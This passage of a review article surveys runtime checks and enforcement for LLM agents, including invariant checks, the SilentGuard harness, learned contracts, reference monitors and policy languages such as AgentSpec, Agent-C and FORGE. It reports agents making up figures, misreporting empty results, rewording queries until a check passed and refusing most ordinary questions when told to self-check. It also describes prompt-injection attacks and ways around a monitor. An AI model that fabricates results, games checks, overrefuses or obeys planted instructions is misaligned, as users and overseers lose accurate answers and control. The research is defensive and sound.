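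The researchers then compared 112 accepted values from three papers with a hand-compiled reference set. Thirty were defective, and 11 of those had the right number under the wrong label. A source check is poor at catching that kind of mistake because the number is in the paper. An earlier version of the software had recorded 110 for one crystal when the paper gave 15.5. The paper used "110" to name a direction in the crystal. A range limit could have caught that error, since 110 was far above any value reported for the material.

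A mislabelled value in the normal range can pass every check. Suppose the example invoice, dated 3 March, also gives a delivery date of 24 February. The model enters the delivery date as the invoice date. If payment is due 30 days after the invoice date, the company pays a week early, and it books the cost in the wrong month. Zhang and colleagues list invoices among the documents where this error is likely, because they contain several dates and amounts in the same format.

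| Check | An error it catches | Why 24 February passes | Why €2,910 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | No payee | It is a date | It is a number |
| Range | A total of €1.44 | It is recent | It is under €10,000 |
| Allowed values | "EURO" as the currency | Dates have no list | Amounts have no list |
| Registry | An invented account number | The supplier is registered | The supplier is registered |
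| Source | A total of €1,400 | It is the printed delivery date | It is the printed account balance |

None of these checks compares the total with the line items and the tax.

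## Checks on relations that correct answers must satisfy

An invariant is a property that holds for every correct result, so any result that violates it is wrong. On most invoices, the line items plus the tax equal the total, and the harness can test this with one sum. The €2,910 total passes every check on a single field but fails this one, because the line items of €950 and €250 plus the €240 tax add up to €1,440.

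### Adding up an invoice

The table shows four wrong records that a model might produce from the same invoice.

| Error in the record | Lines plus tax | Total in the record | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account balance in place of the total | €1,440 | €2,910 | Yes |
| €950 misread as €590 | €1,080 | €1,440 | Yes |
| Another registered supplier as payee | €1,440 | €1,440 | No |
| €950 misread as €850, and €250 as €350 | €1,440 | €1,440 | No |

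The check misses the wrong payee because the sum includes only amounts. In the last row, two errors cancel out, so the company pays the right total. But if the two items belong to different departments, the company charges one €100 too little and the other €100 too much.

Two misreadings seldom cancel out by chance, but errors with a common cause can agree more often. Suppose the model skips the €250 line and, instead of copying the printed total, adds up the amounts it has found. It returns €950 in line items, €240 in tax and a total of €1,190. The record balances, and the company underpays by €250. Checking the addition tests the record only if the model reads the total separately from the lines. A second invariant would catch this error, since the tax should be 20% of the line items, and 20% of €950 is €190, not €240.

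Even simple arithmetic checks depend on assumptions. If a supplier prints a €15 delivery charge outside the list of items, a correct record will fail the check. When suppliers round the tax on each line, the total can be off by a cent or two, so engineers usually allow a small tolerance.

Similar relations exist for models that process video or sensor data. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes short functions that compare model outputs with each other. A car that appears in the first and third frames of a video should also appear in the second. A self-driving car's laser scanner and camera should detect the same vehicles, and if they disagree, at least one is wrong. A heart monitor shouldn't switch its diagnosis back and forth within 30 seconds, because medical guidelines require at least that much signal to identify the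 irregular rhythm it checks for.

Each function took at most 60 lines of code. The researchers inspected 50 flagged cases per function and found a real model error in 88–100% of them. In the traffic video, some of those errors ranked around the 94th percentile of the model's confidence, so a monitor that flagged only uncertain outputs would have missed them. These figures don't show how many errors the functions missed.

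### Asking a related question

Some answers, such as a database's reply of "120" when an agent asks how many records match a search, have no parts to compare, so nothing in the reply shows whether it is right. Software can still ask a second question whose answer should be related to the first in a known way. Computer scientists call this link a metamorphic relation, and in 1998 T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed using such relations to test programs. For example, the sine of an angle equals the sine of 180° minus that angle, so a programmer who doesn't know the sine of 37° can still check that a program returns the same value for 143°. If the values differ, at least one is wrong, but both may be wrong even if they match.

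The invoice company could run the model again with the line items in reverse order, which shouldn't change the total. This might expose a model that picks the last amount in the list. It wouldn't catch a model that took the account balance both times.

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo, Ye and Dang used a metamorphic relation to test commercial APIs, which programs use to send requests to online services. They compared three requests: one without a filter, one with a valid value for that filter, and one with an altered value such as "vice_president". If the valid value changes the results but the altered value returns the same results as no filter, the server has dropped the filter. They sent the unfiltered request twice because live data can change between calls, as when one count fell from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042.

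Researchers tried 219 altered values and names on services from 27 vendors. The best predictor of a silent failure was how the vendor had published its rules. When the rule for a field was in the machine-readable schema, none of 111 bad requests failed silently, nearly always because a validator rejected the request before it reached the vendor. When the rule was only in the written documentation, 44 of 61 failed silently. In a separate survey of 2,501 public API descriptions, 40% had at least one rule in prose that the schema left out. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose gateway ran the validator, though the survey doesn't depend on that gateway.

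In 94 runs with these services that ended with an empty result, the agent tried another value only 11 times and never found one that worked. In 41% of these runs it told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. One field's documentation gave "executive" as an example but didn't list the other accepted terms, and the models picked a term the server didn't accept in all 88 attempts. After the researchers added the full list to the schema, the models made this mistake in none of 89 attempts.

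Like other metamorphic relations, the three-request test can show that a server ignored a request, but not that the agent made the wrong request. The researchers found this limitation on a car-search service. Its documentation described the vehicle's condition as "used or new", although the server also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When the task was to find certified pre-owned cars, the agents sent "used" all 23 times. The server applied that filter correctly and returned plausible cars of the wrong kind.

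### The count identity

For counts there is a stricter relation. Suppose a catalogue of 400 tissue samples contains 120 tumour samples, of which 45 passed quality control and 75 did not. Let A stand for "is a tumour sample", B for "passed quality control" and N for the number of records that match. Every record in A either satisfies B or doesn't, so

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

and 45 + 75 = 120. Now suppose an agent misnames the quality filter and the API ignores it. The agent asks for A and B and gets 120. The harness then sends the other two queries itself. The API ignores the quality filter there too and returns 120 each time. Since 120 + 120 is not 120, the harness knows that the API has not answered the question correctly.

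| What the API does | N(A and B) | N(A and not B) | N(A) | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 45 | 75 | 120 | holds |
| Ignores B | 120 | 120 | 120 | fails |
| Adds one to every count | 46 | 76 | 121 | fails |
| Never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | fails |
| Counts ten "passed with remarks" samples as passed | 55 | 65 | 120 | holds |

In the last row, the API uses the same wrong meaning of "passed" everywhere, so its answers agree with each other.

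The harness has to repeat the test for each condition. Suppose the API ignores A instead of B, and 60 samples in the whole catalogue passed quality control. When the harness negates B, the API returns 60 for "A and B", 340 for "A and not B" and 400 for A, so the counts add up despite the fault. The fault shows only when the harness negates A, because the API then returns 60 for each of "B and A", "B and not A" and B, and 60 + 60 is not 60. Each condition therefore needs two extra queries.

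The identity is an exact check only if every record has a value for B. Many databases leave records with a blank B out of both "B" and "not B". With five such records, a correct API might return counts of 45 and 70 but a total of 120. The counts can also change between queries on a live database.

### SilentGuard

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, by Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, presents SilentGuard, a harness with the count identity built in. The researchers first probed 15 public APIs for research data and found silent faults in 11. Ten of them ignored at least one plausible misspelling of a filter's name and returned the unfiltered count with status code 200. The chemistry database ChEMBL reported 2,921,148 records, about 691 times the correct 4,225. Six APIs cut a long page of results short without returning an error, and three ignored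 a filter whose value had a typo.

SilentGuard combines exact checks with learned checks, which software infers from past good results. A learned check can raise a false alarm when a correct result happens to look new. SilentGuard estimates that risk as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of good examples on which the check has held. After ten examples the estimate is 1/12, or about 8%. For an exact check it is zero. The harness handles each tool result as follows:

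1. It runs the checks and releases a result that passes.
2. If a check fails, it sends the same call again and releases the new result if that one passes.
3. If the second result fails a check with an estimated false-alarm risk of 1% or less, the harness withholds the value. In practice this means an exact check, since a learned one would need at least 98 good examples.
4. If only less certain checks fail, the harness leaves the value visible and adds a warning.

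For counts, the harness also checks the agent's final answer and accepts only a number from a query that passed. It rejects any other number twice and then answers that the count cannot be determined.

In the main experiment, agents received 36 questions about a synthetic catalogue of 400 records. In faulty runs, the server applied one of six faults to every call. Seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs without protection and in 1.7% with SilentGuard. In fault-free runs, they were right 84.9% of the time with or without SilentGuard. For three frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, SilentGuard reduced the rate of wrong counts in faulty runs from 70.2% to 0.5%. The identity can detect all six faults, so these figures show what happens after detection more than how many faults it would detect elsewhere.

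### Evidence, permission and enforcement

With a simple warning from the same count check, 70.1% of answers were still wrong, barely fewer than with no protection. Dip and colleagues ran several comparisons to find out why. In the table, a "judge" is a second language model that rates each result as trustworthy or suspect.

| Setup | Uses the count check | Agent may answer "cannot be determined" | Harness blocks | Wrong answers |
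|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | no | no | no | 74.0% |
| General caution in the prompt | no | yes | no | 73.3% |
| Judge without the extra counts | no | yes | yes | 70.8% |
| Judge with the extra counts | yes | no | no | 71.2% |
| Warning | yes | no | no | 70.1% |
| Warning with permission | yes | yes | no | 18.2% |
| Judge with the extra counts | yes | yes | yes | 6.1% |
| SilentGuard | yes | yes | yes | 1.7% |

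The agents needed the results of the extra queries. A judge that saw only the request and the reply could not tell a false count of 120 from a true one, so blocking on its verdict made almost no difference. With the extra counts, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the clean ones.

Evidence alone usually didn't change the answers. When the judge only gave advice, agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of flagged runs. They had noticed the problem, since their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They apparently assumed that the task required a number.

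Allowing models in the prompt to answer "cannot be determined" helped a great deal, but only in combination with evidence. It cut the error rate after a warning to 18.2%. Error rates ranged from 0% to 59% across models, so a company that changed models could lose most of the benefit without noticing.

Enforcement made the results much more uniform, and no open model exceeded 4% wrong answers. SilentGuard's message about a withheld value also permits the agent to abstain, so its 1.7% should be compared with the 18.2% in the table. That drop comes mostly from taking the decision away from the model. Hiding the failed number also helped. A variant that accepted only checked counts but left the failed one visible produced 8.8% wrong answers, about half of them because agents kept rewording the query until a different one passed and then reported its result.

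For the GPT-5.6 models, it matters who runs the check. When told to test the identity themselves, the models gave wrong answers only 4.5% of the time, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because they refused most questions. With SilentGuard, their accuracy on fault-free tasks was 98.1%. A warning from the harness was nearly enough to stop Sol from giving wrong answers, with 11.3% still wrong, but Terra and Luna were still wrong 53.9% and 63.2% of the time.

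### What withholding costs

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by declining to answer. In the faulty runs of the open models, 95.8% of answers were "cannot be determined", and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. For example, one of the six faults made the server ignore the word "not". The original question didn't contain that word, so its count was correct, but the harness's own test queries did, so the identity failed and the harness withheld the count.

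The trade-off between answering more questions and getting fewer wrong depends on how often faults occur. The researchers calculate that if a quarter of calls were faulty, an unprotected agent would answer 90% of questions and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, it would answer 67% and get 3.3% wrong. The checks roughly doubled the time per faulty run, from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds, while a judge took 47.2 seconds.

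After finalizing the method, the researchers wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct ones fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All 53 remaining wrong answers came from faults that left the identity intact, such as a text search that matched word stems instead of whole words. An API designed to keep its false counts consistent got past the full check 97% of the time. Tests that rely entirely on the API's own replies can do little to catch this kind of fault.

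A harness that repairs bad counts instead of withholding them can release many wrong answers when it meets new faults. One tested version recounted the records by another route and released the new number if that route passed its own check. It worked well on the original faults, with 57.3% of answers correct and 3.0% wrong. On the six new faults, it returned 79 correct counts, against 41 for SilentGuard, but also 102 wrong ones. It marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. A user could not have told these from correct ones and would probably have trusted them more than an ordinary answer.

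### Contracts learned from clean runs

The count identity works for filtered counts, but weather reports and flight bookings have no such formula. For these, software can look for regularities in past results. *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) describes a tool called Daikon that does this for ordinary programs. Daikon records the values of a program's variables over many runs and tests a long list of possible invariants against them, such as "x is never zero". It reports the invariants it has tested often enough without finding a counterexample.

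Nimmer and Ernst (2001) note in *Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants* that an invariant learned this way may fail on a later, correct run. For example, if every invoice in a company's sample has a positive total, the software will learn that totals are positive. The first credit note, which has a negative total, will then set off a false alarm.

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, applied the idea to the tools that agents call. They refer to the learned invariants as contracts and mine them from clean traces, which are records of tool calls and results from runs without faults:

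1. The software collects all the recorded calls and results for each tool.
2. It looks for fields that are always present, values that always have the same type, and results that repeat a value from the request, such as a flight number. It also looks for numbers that are always positive, categories with few possible values, dates that always come in the same order, and pairs of numbers that fit one straight-line formula.
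3. It keeps a regularity only if every relevant example agrees and there are enough of them. A positive number needs three examples and a formula needs four.
4. While the agent works, the monitor compares each new result with the contracts for that tool. If one fails, the monitor leaves the result in place and attaches a note that names the broken contract and lists other tools that could do the same step.

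The researchers tested this on ToolMaze, a set of 400 multi-step tasks with 270 simulated tools (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *When Tools Fail*). ToolMaze makes a tool return a well-formed but false result, either on the first call only or on every call. The false results include physically impossible values, contradictions and missing fields, so a careful reader could often spot them. Three-quarters of the tasks offer more than one way to do some step, and the alternative still works when the agent's first choice fails. Even when the prompt warned them about faulty tools, agents recovered from these silent faults 37 percentage points less often than from faults with an error message.

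On the two hardest levels of ToolMaze, the contracts detected 79.6% of silent faults and flagged 1.39% of clean results. They were always tested on different tasks from those used to write them. Four models together completed 28.1% of runs (90 of 320) with the monitor's notes, compared with 10.9% (35 of 320) without them. A fifth model improved from 5 to 20 completed runs out of 80.

The note's list of alternative tools seems to have helped the agents more than its explanation of the fault. In a follow-up with two models, Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a general caution to every tool result, with or without the list. The agents completed 29 of 114 runs with no note, 30 with the caution alone and 43 with the caution and the list. In a separate comparison, naming the exact contract that had failed worked no better than a general caution. Neither test was large enough to rule out a moderate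 effect.

The monitor was worse at detecting faults it wasn't designed around. Someone who hadn't seen the contracts wrote faults of eight types, taken from a published list of real incidents, and the monitor caught about 46% of them. For one model, it caught 25 of 30 faults that changed a structured value but only 6 of 27 that corrupted text plausibly. The notes didn't raise completion in this test, partly because agents finished about two-thirds of the tasks despite the fault. In some of those finished tasks, a false value had spread into later steps, which the completion score didn't show.

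### Advice or enforcement

Panthi and Abdelfattah argue that a monitor should only advise the agent. Learned contracts are sometimes wrong, and an agent can ignore a mistaken note but can't use a correct result that the harness has removed. Still, advice isn't harmless. Agents completed 74 of 114 fault-free runs with the monitor and the same number without it, but five runs succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it.

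Dip and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for exact checks, because their agents reported bad counts despite the warning. They also ran Outcome Monitors on their count questions, and 72.2% of answers were still wrong. That result is weak evidence about advice, because the contracts fired in only 3.5% of the faulty runs. For example, a wrong count of 120 breaks no contract, because it is a positive whole number in the right field. Blocking on those contracts still left 70.9% of answers wrong. The count check's warning is a better test of advice because it reached the agents, and it left 70.1% wrong.

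Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. In ToolMaze, an agent that suspects a fault can often identify it and switch to a tool that works. Zhu and colleagues found that a warning in the prompt, with no monitor, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on one-time silent faults from 6.75% to 43.25%. A similar prompt did not help on the count questions, where the false number looks normal and no other tool provides the correct one. The studies also used different scoring. Panthi and Abdelfattah counted completed tasks, which rewards an agent for trying another route, while Dip and colleagues counted wrong answers, which rewards it for stopping.

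SilentGuard only issues warnings on ToolMaze, because none of its learned contracts there has enough examples to justify withholding a value. It completed 36.0% of the tasks with silent faults, compared with 30.5% for Outcome Monitors. Switching from warnings to withholding made little difference on a smaller set (32.1% against 33.5%). Sending every call twice and keeping the second result did better than both systems, completing 43.7%, because half of ToolMaze's silent faults disappear after the first call. But that method also repeated a booking, payment or message more than twice per run on average, which would be unacceptable in an invoice system.

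Blocking a result and offering an alternative work well together when an exact check is available. Dip and colleagues gave agents nine real APIs with one wrong filter name in the documentation. Without protection, 89.8% of the open models' answers were wrong and 3.5% were correct. With SilentGuard, 21.3% were wrong and 69.5% were correct. Nearly all of the gain came from a simple exact check that needs no extra queries. Before a request goes out, the harness compares the request's filter names with the API's published list, rejects any that aren't on it, and shows the agent the permitted names. With this check alone, 21.0% of answers were wrong.

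The list helped most when it contained the name the agent needed. On the five APIs where it did, at most 6% of answers were wrong. The other four require the filter to be written inside the search text in a special notation. The list didn't show the agent how to write this, and 29% to 57% of answers were still wrong.

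## Rules that block an action before it runs

A payment is hard to reverse once the bank has sent it, unlike a wrong figure in a database, which a clerk can correct. Agents that move money, cancel bookings or send emails therefore need checks before they act. The rules in this section control what an agent can change, whereas SilentGuard withholds suspect results that an agent has read.

Security engineers call the component that enforces such rules a reference monitor. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson set three requirements for one. Every attempt to use a protected resource must go through it, the programs it controls must not be able to alter it, and it must be small enough for engineers to test thoroughly. In an agent system, the monitor is ordinary code in the harness, outside the model. It compares each tool call with written rules and either runs the call or rejects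 it. It can reject a forbidden call whether the model misread a document, forgot an instruction or followed a command that an attacker planted in an email, because the call looks the same in each case.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) points out that a monitor can guarantee compliance only if it intercepts every relevant action and has accurate facts about the system. For example, an agent that can run its own programs as well as call the payment tool may be able to contact the bank directly, bypassing the monitor.

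### One payment call

In the invoice example, a gate with a €10,000 limit let the wrong payment of €2,910 through. A better rule checks the company's records and blocks any payment to a supplier that exceeds the amount the supplier has billed minus the amount already paid or scheduled.

1. The model issues a tool call to pay the supplier €2,910. The harness sends it to the monitor instead of the bank.
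2. The monitor selects the rules that apply to the payment tool.
3. It looks up the supplier's own statement, which shows €2,910 billed, and the payment queue, which already holds €1,470 for the earlier invoice. That leaves €1,440.
4. Since €2,910 is more than €1,440, the monitor rejects the call, and the harness doesn't contact the bank.
5. The model receives a structured rejection in place of the bank's confirmation.

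| Field in the rejection | Value |
|---|---|
| Decision | Rejected |
| Rule | Supplier balance |
| Proposed amount | €2,910 |
| Open amount | €1,440 |
| Reason | The payment exceeds the open amount for this supplier |

The model can now reread the invoice and submit a new call for €1,440, which passes. If the new call also failed, the company would need another way to handle the invoice, such as passing it to a clerk.

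The rule sets only an upper limit, so if the model skips a line item and proposes €1,190, the monitor lets the payment through. If the rejection states the open amount, the model may also copy that number without rereading the invoice. The number would be right here by luck, but if the supplier had a second unpaid invoice, the open amount would cover both.

A rule that depends on stored data can also fail when the monitor checks two actions at once. If two agents propose to pay the same €1,440 at the same moment, the monitor could find €1,440 open both times and allow both payments. To prevent this, the software has to reserve the money as soon as it approves the first payment.

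### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that observes a single run of a program, and can only stop that run, can enforce only safety properties. A safety property states that something bad never happens, such as "The company never pays a supplier more than the open amount." An overpayment breaks this rule no matter what the agent does later, so the monitor can identify the exact step to block.

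A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as "the agent eventually pays every valid invoice". An invoice that is still unpaid after a week doesn't break this rule, because the agent may pay it tomorrow. The same is true however long the agent has been running, so a monitor can never correctly report a violation during the run. Stopping the agent wouldn't enforce the rule either, because the invoice would remain unpaid.

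Adding a deadline such as "within 30 days" makes the failure detectable, because the company then breaks the rule at a definite moment. But a monitor that can only block actions can't prevent that failure, since it can't keep the deadline from passing.

Some rules depend on more than one run. For example, an email reveals something about a secret file if the agent would have written a different email had the file been different, but the monitor has no record of that other run. Engineers can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as blocking all outside email after the agent has opened the file. This stricter rule is a safety property, but it also blocks harmless emails.

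### Rules about a single action

The simplest rule languages attach a condition to one kind of action. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. One of their examples covers money transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so when the agent is about to transfer money to someone outside the user's family, the harness pauses and asks the user to confirm. The developer writes the test for family members as an ordinary function. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or ask a language model to reconsider. If nobody is watching the system, a request for confirmation leaves the payment waiting.

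Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three settings. One rule allowed a household robot agent to pour water on a houseplant but not on a laptop. The robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category without the rules, and none in any of the ten categories with them. The share of harmless tasks it completed fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system using the rules obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios.

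The third agent wrote and ran code in response to risky instructions. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run (79%), or 91% excluding two categories in which its code didn't contain the intended fault. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. Evaluating the rules' conditions took less than three milliseconds on average, while a typical run of the code agent took 25 seconds.

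These results show that simple rules can stop known hazards with very little delay. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar hazards, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested.

### Rules about the order of actions

A shop's agent may open a customer's order, but only after it has confirmed who the customer is. The call to open the order looks the same in both cases, so the monitor has to know what came before. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system for such rules called Agent-C. In plain words, their rule for this case is:

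- before the agent opens an order, it must have looked up the customer by email;
- the lookup must have found a user;
- that user must own the order, and the order must exist.

Agent-C applies its rules while the model is still producing the tool call:

1. It keeps a list of all earlier calls, with their inputs, their results and the relevant stored data.
2. It splits the text of the new call into a tool name and arguments.
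3. It looks up any data that the rule needs, such as the owner of the order.
4. It adds the new call to the list and translates the list and the rules into a logical formula. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together, tests the formula.
5. If the test fails, Agent-C deletes the tokens of the call and has the model generate another. After a fixed number of failures, it gives the model an error message instead.

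Agent-C extends constrained decoding from the format of a call to its place in a sequence. Deleting only part of a call requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers don't fully expose. With their models, Agent-C discards the whole call and requests a new one, which uses more tokens. Either way, a forbidden call never reaches the tool.

On τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The design should produce perfect compliance wherever the formal rules match the policy, so the effect on completed tasks is more informative. The share of tasks that the agent completed while following the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. In the same study, open-weight models complied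 38% of the time without protection, 82% with AgentSpec rules and 100% with Agent-C.

Agent-C also accepts rules about what must happen later, such as "after opening a file, close it". An open file doesn't violate this rule while the agent is working, because the agent may still close it. Agent-C therefore checks the rule when the model tries to finish. If the file is still open, the run ends in an error state. Agent-C has detected the violation but hasn't closed the file, which is the limit that Schneider's result describes.

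### Rules about where data came from

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside company, and the document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to a stranger. The agent reads a confidential file and proposes an email to the stranger's address. The agent is normally allowed to take each of these kinds of steps, but combining them is dangerous.

Palumbo and colleagues built the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems, which they have since renamed FORGE, for rules of this kind. It records every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph and draws an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a language for querying databases. The rule for the email is:

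```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE blocks an action if it sends data outside and both an untrusted source and confidential data may have influenced it. Further rules spread the labels along the arrows between events, so an event is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source or depends on a tainted event. The arrows leading to the proposed email trace back to both the outside document and the confidential file, so FORGE blocks the email. It would allow an email based on the outside document alone.

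FORGE's graph treats everything in the model's prompt as a possible influence on its next output, so one untrusted document taints all the agent's later actions. In the invoice system, a ban on tainted payments would block every payment, because each one starts with a document from outside. A more useful rule would check individual values. It would allow the amount to come from the invoice but require the bank account number to come from the company's supplier database. This would block payment to a criminal's account listed on a forged invoice.

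Palumbo and colleagues compared a broad rule with narrower ones on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in tool results. All three setups in the table also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results to remind the model of its task.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Broad rule against acting on untrusted content | 0.6% | 33.2% |
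| Rules on individual actions and values | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The narrower rules stopped nearly as many attacks and let the agent complete far more tasks, though still about a quarter fewer than with no rules. In customer service, where the agents faced difficult policies but no hidden instructions, average success across three models rose with the rules, from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) gives the system's original headline result as an increase in policy compliance from 48% to 93%.

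The three designs differ mainly in how much of the run a rule can use and in what follows a violation:

| System | When it checks | What a rule can use | After a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Before an action, after a change or at the end | The action and the run so far | Stops, asks the user, runs a set action or has a model reconsider |
| Agent-C | While the model generates a call | The ordered list of calls and stored data | Has the model generate another call |
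| Policy Compiler (FORGE) | After the model proposes an action | A graph of possible influences | Blocks the action and returns the reason |

### Gates on an airline's booking tools

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested how much a few simple gates can achieve on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's tools are permissive. The cancellation tool, for instance, cancels any booking that exists, even if the airline's policy forbids the cancellation. In 78% of failures by an agent running GPT-4o mini, the final database was wrong and no tool had reported an error.

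The researchers wrote four gates, each a short function that reads the proposed call and the current database. They block cancellations that the policy doesn't allow, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record that the agent hasn't read first. With these gates, the agent completed 105 of 250 runs (42.0%) instead of 74 (29.6%). A repeat with 750 new runs per setup gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of the tasks in all five attempts, compared with 8% before.

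Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked an action, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The individual gates varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked change. Precision is the share of blocks that were correct.

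| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate nearly always blocked changes that the agent should have made. The researchers attribute almost all of the improvement to the cancellation gate. When they removed each of five candidate gates one at a time, removing the cancellation gate lowered success by two points, while removing any other raised it by three to six. A two-point drop is hard to reconcile with a total gain of twelve. The paper gives no margin of error for these changes, so they are a rough guide at best.

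One task shows why a gate should read stored data. The simulated customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agents handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the gates, but in at most one of 16 without them. The gate took the facts from the booking record, so the false information had no effect on it. In another task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which found no permitted solution and failed all five attempts.

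The repeat experiment used new runs of the same 50 tasks, so the study doesn't show how the gates would perform on other tasks. Part of the benefit may come from the rejection messages, which tell the agent what was wrong. A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates, but the researchers didn't repeat that test, and the margin of error for the improvement extends almost to zero.

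Gates add little where the tools already enforce the policy. In the benchmark's retail section, a forbidden cancellation returns an error and changes nothing. The success rate there was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug in a gate, which blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. A company that controls its tools can put the rules inside them, so that the rules apply to every program that uses those tools.

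### The verifier tax

Some systems use a language model to decide whether an action may run. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested this on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the protected setup, the same model planned the next step, proposed an action as the agent, and then judged that action as the verifier, with a different prompt for each role. The verifier's prompt included the company's policy. The agent could revise a rejected action, but after three rejections in one turn the system accepted the last proposal anyway, which happened in fewer than 1.5% of runs.

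The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of runs were safe successes, meaning that they ended in the correct state without breaking a rule on the way. Blocked agents often failed to find a compliant way to reach the goal. The setup used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the agent alone. The researchers call this overhead the verifier tax, though part of it comes from the planning step.

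| Model and tasks | Success, agent alone | Success, with verifier | Safe success, agent alone | Safe success, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The rate of safe success was already close to zero without the verifier, and adding the verifier didn't raise it much.

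The 94% figure probably covers only some of the violations. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, where an audit script found at least one violation in about 94% of runs. Yet the researchers list only 157 interventions for the 345 runs with the policy verifier, so the verifier must have approved many actions that the audit counted as violations.

Reddy and colleagues got a much better result mainly because their gates were fixed code. The cancellation gate looked up the booking and applied the same condition every time, and all 161 of its blocks were correct. The small verifier model had to judge from text and sometimes confused permitted identity checks with actions that require an identity check. Fixed gates also need no extra model calls.

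The two studies also measured different things. Reddy and colleagues counted a run as successful if the database ended up correct, even if the agent had skipped a required step. By that looser standard, the verifier changed the success rate by between −3.4 and +0.6 percentage points, while the airline gates raised it by 12.4 points. The gates also covered only a few rules, chosen because the database shows whether a call breaks them. Sah and colleagues recommend moving some of the verifier's work into ordinary code.

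### Writing the rules

Company policies are written in ordinary language and have to be translated into code. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, by Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, describes software that compiles policy documents into guard code before deployment. The guard code then runs before each of the agent's actions. However, a translation can be valid code and still have the wrong meaning.

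A translator could turn the sentence "Never pay the same invoice twice" into a rule that rejects a payment if its invoice number is already on the list of payments. That rule would run without errors, but it would allow the €2,910 payment, because the new invoice has a new number and the duplicate is hidden in the amount. It would also reject the second instalment of a bill that the supplier agreed to split.

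*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, calls translation into formal language the main bottleneck. It cites a benchmark in which language models translated task descriptions into the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal language for planning software. GPT-4o's translations were grammatically correct 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better. The benchmark also tested planning problems rather than company rules, so its figures are only indirect evidence about rules that block actions.

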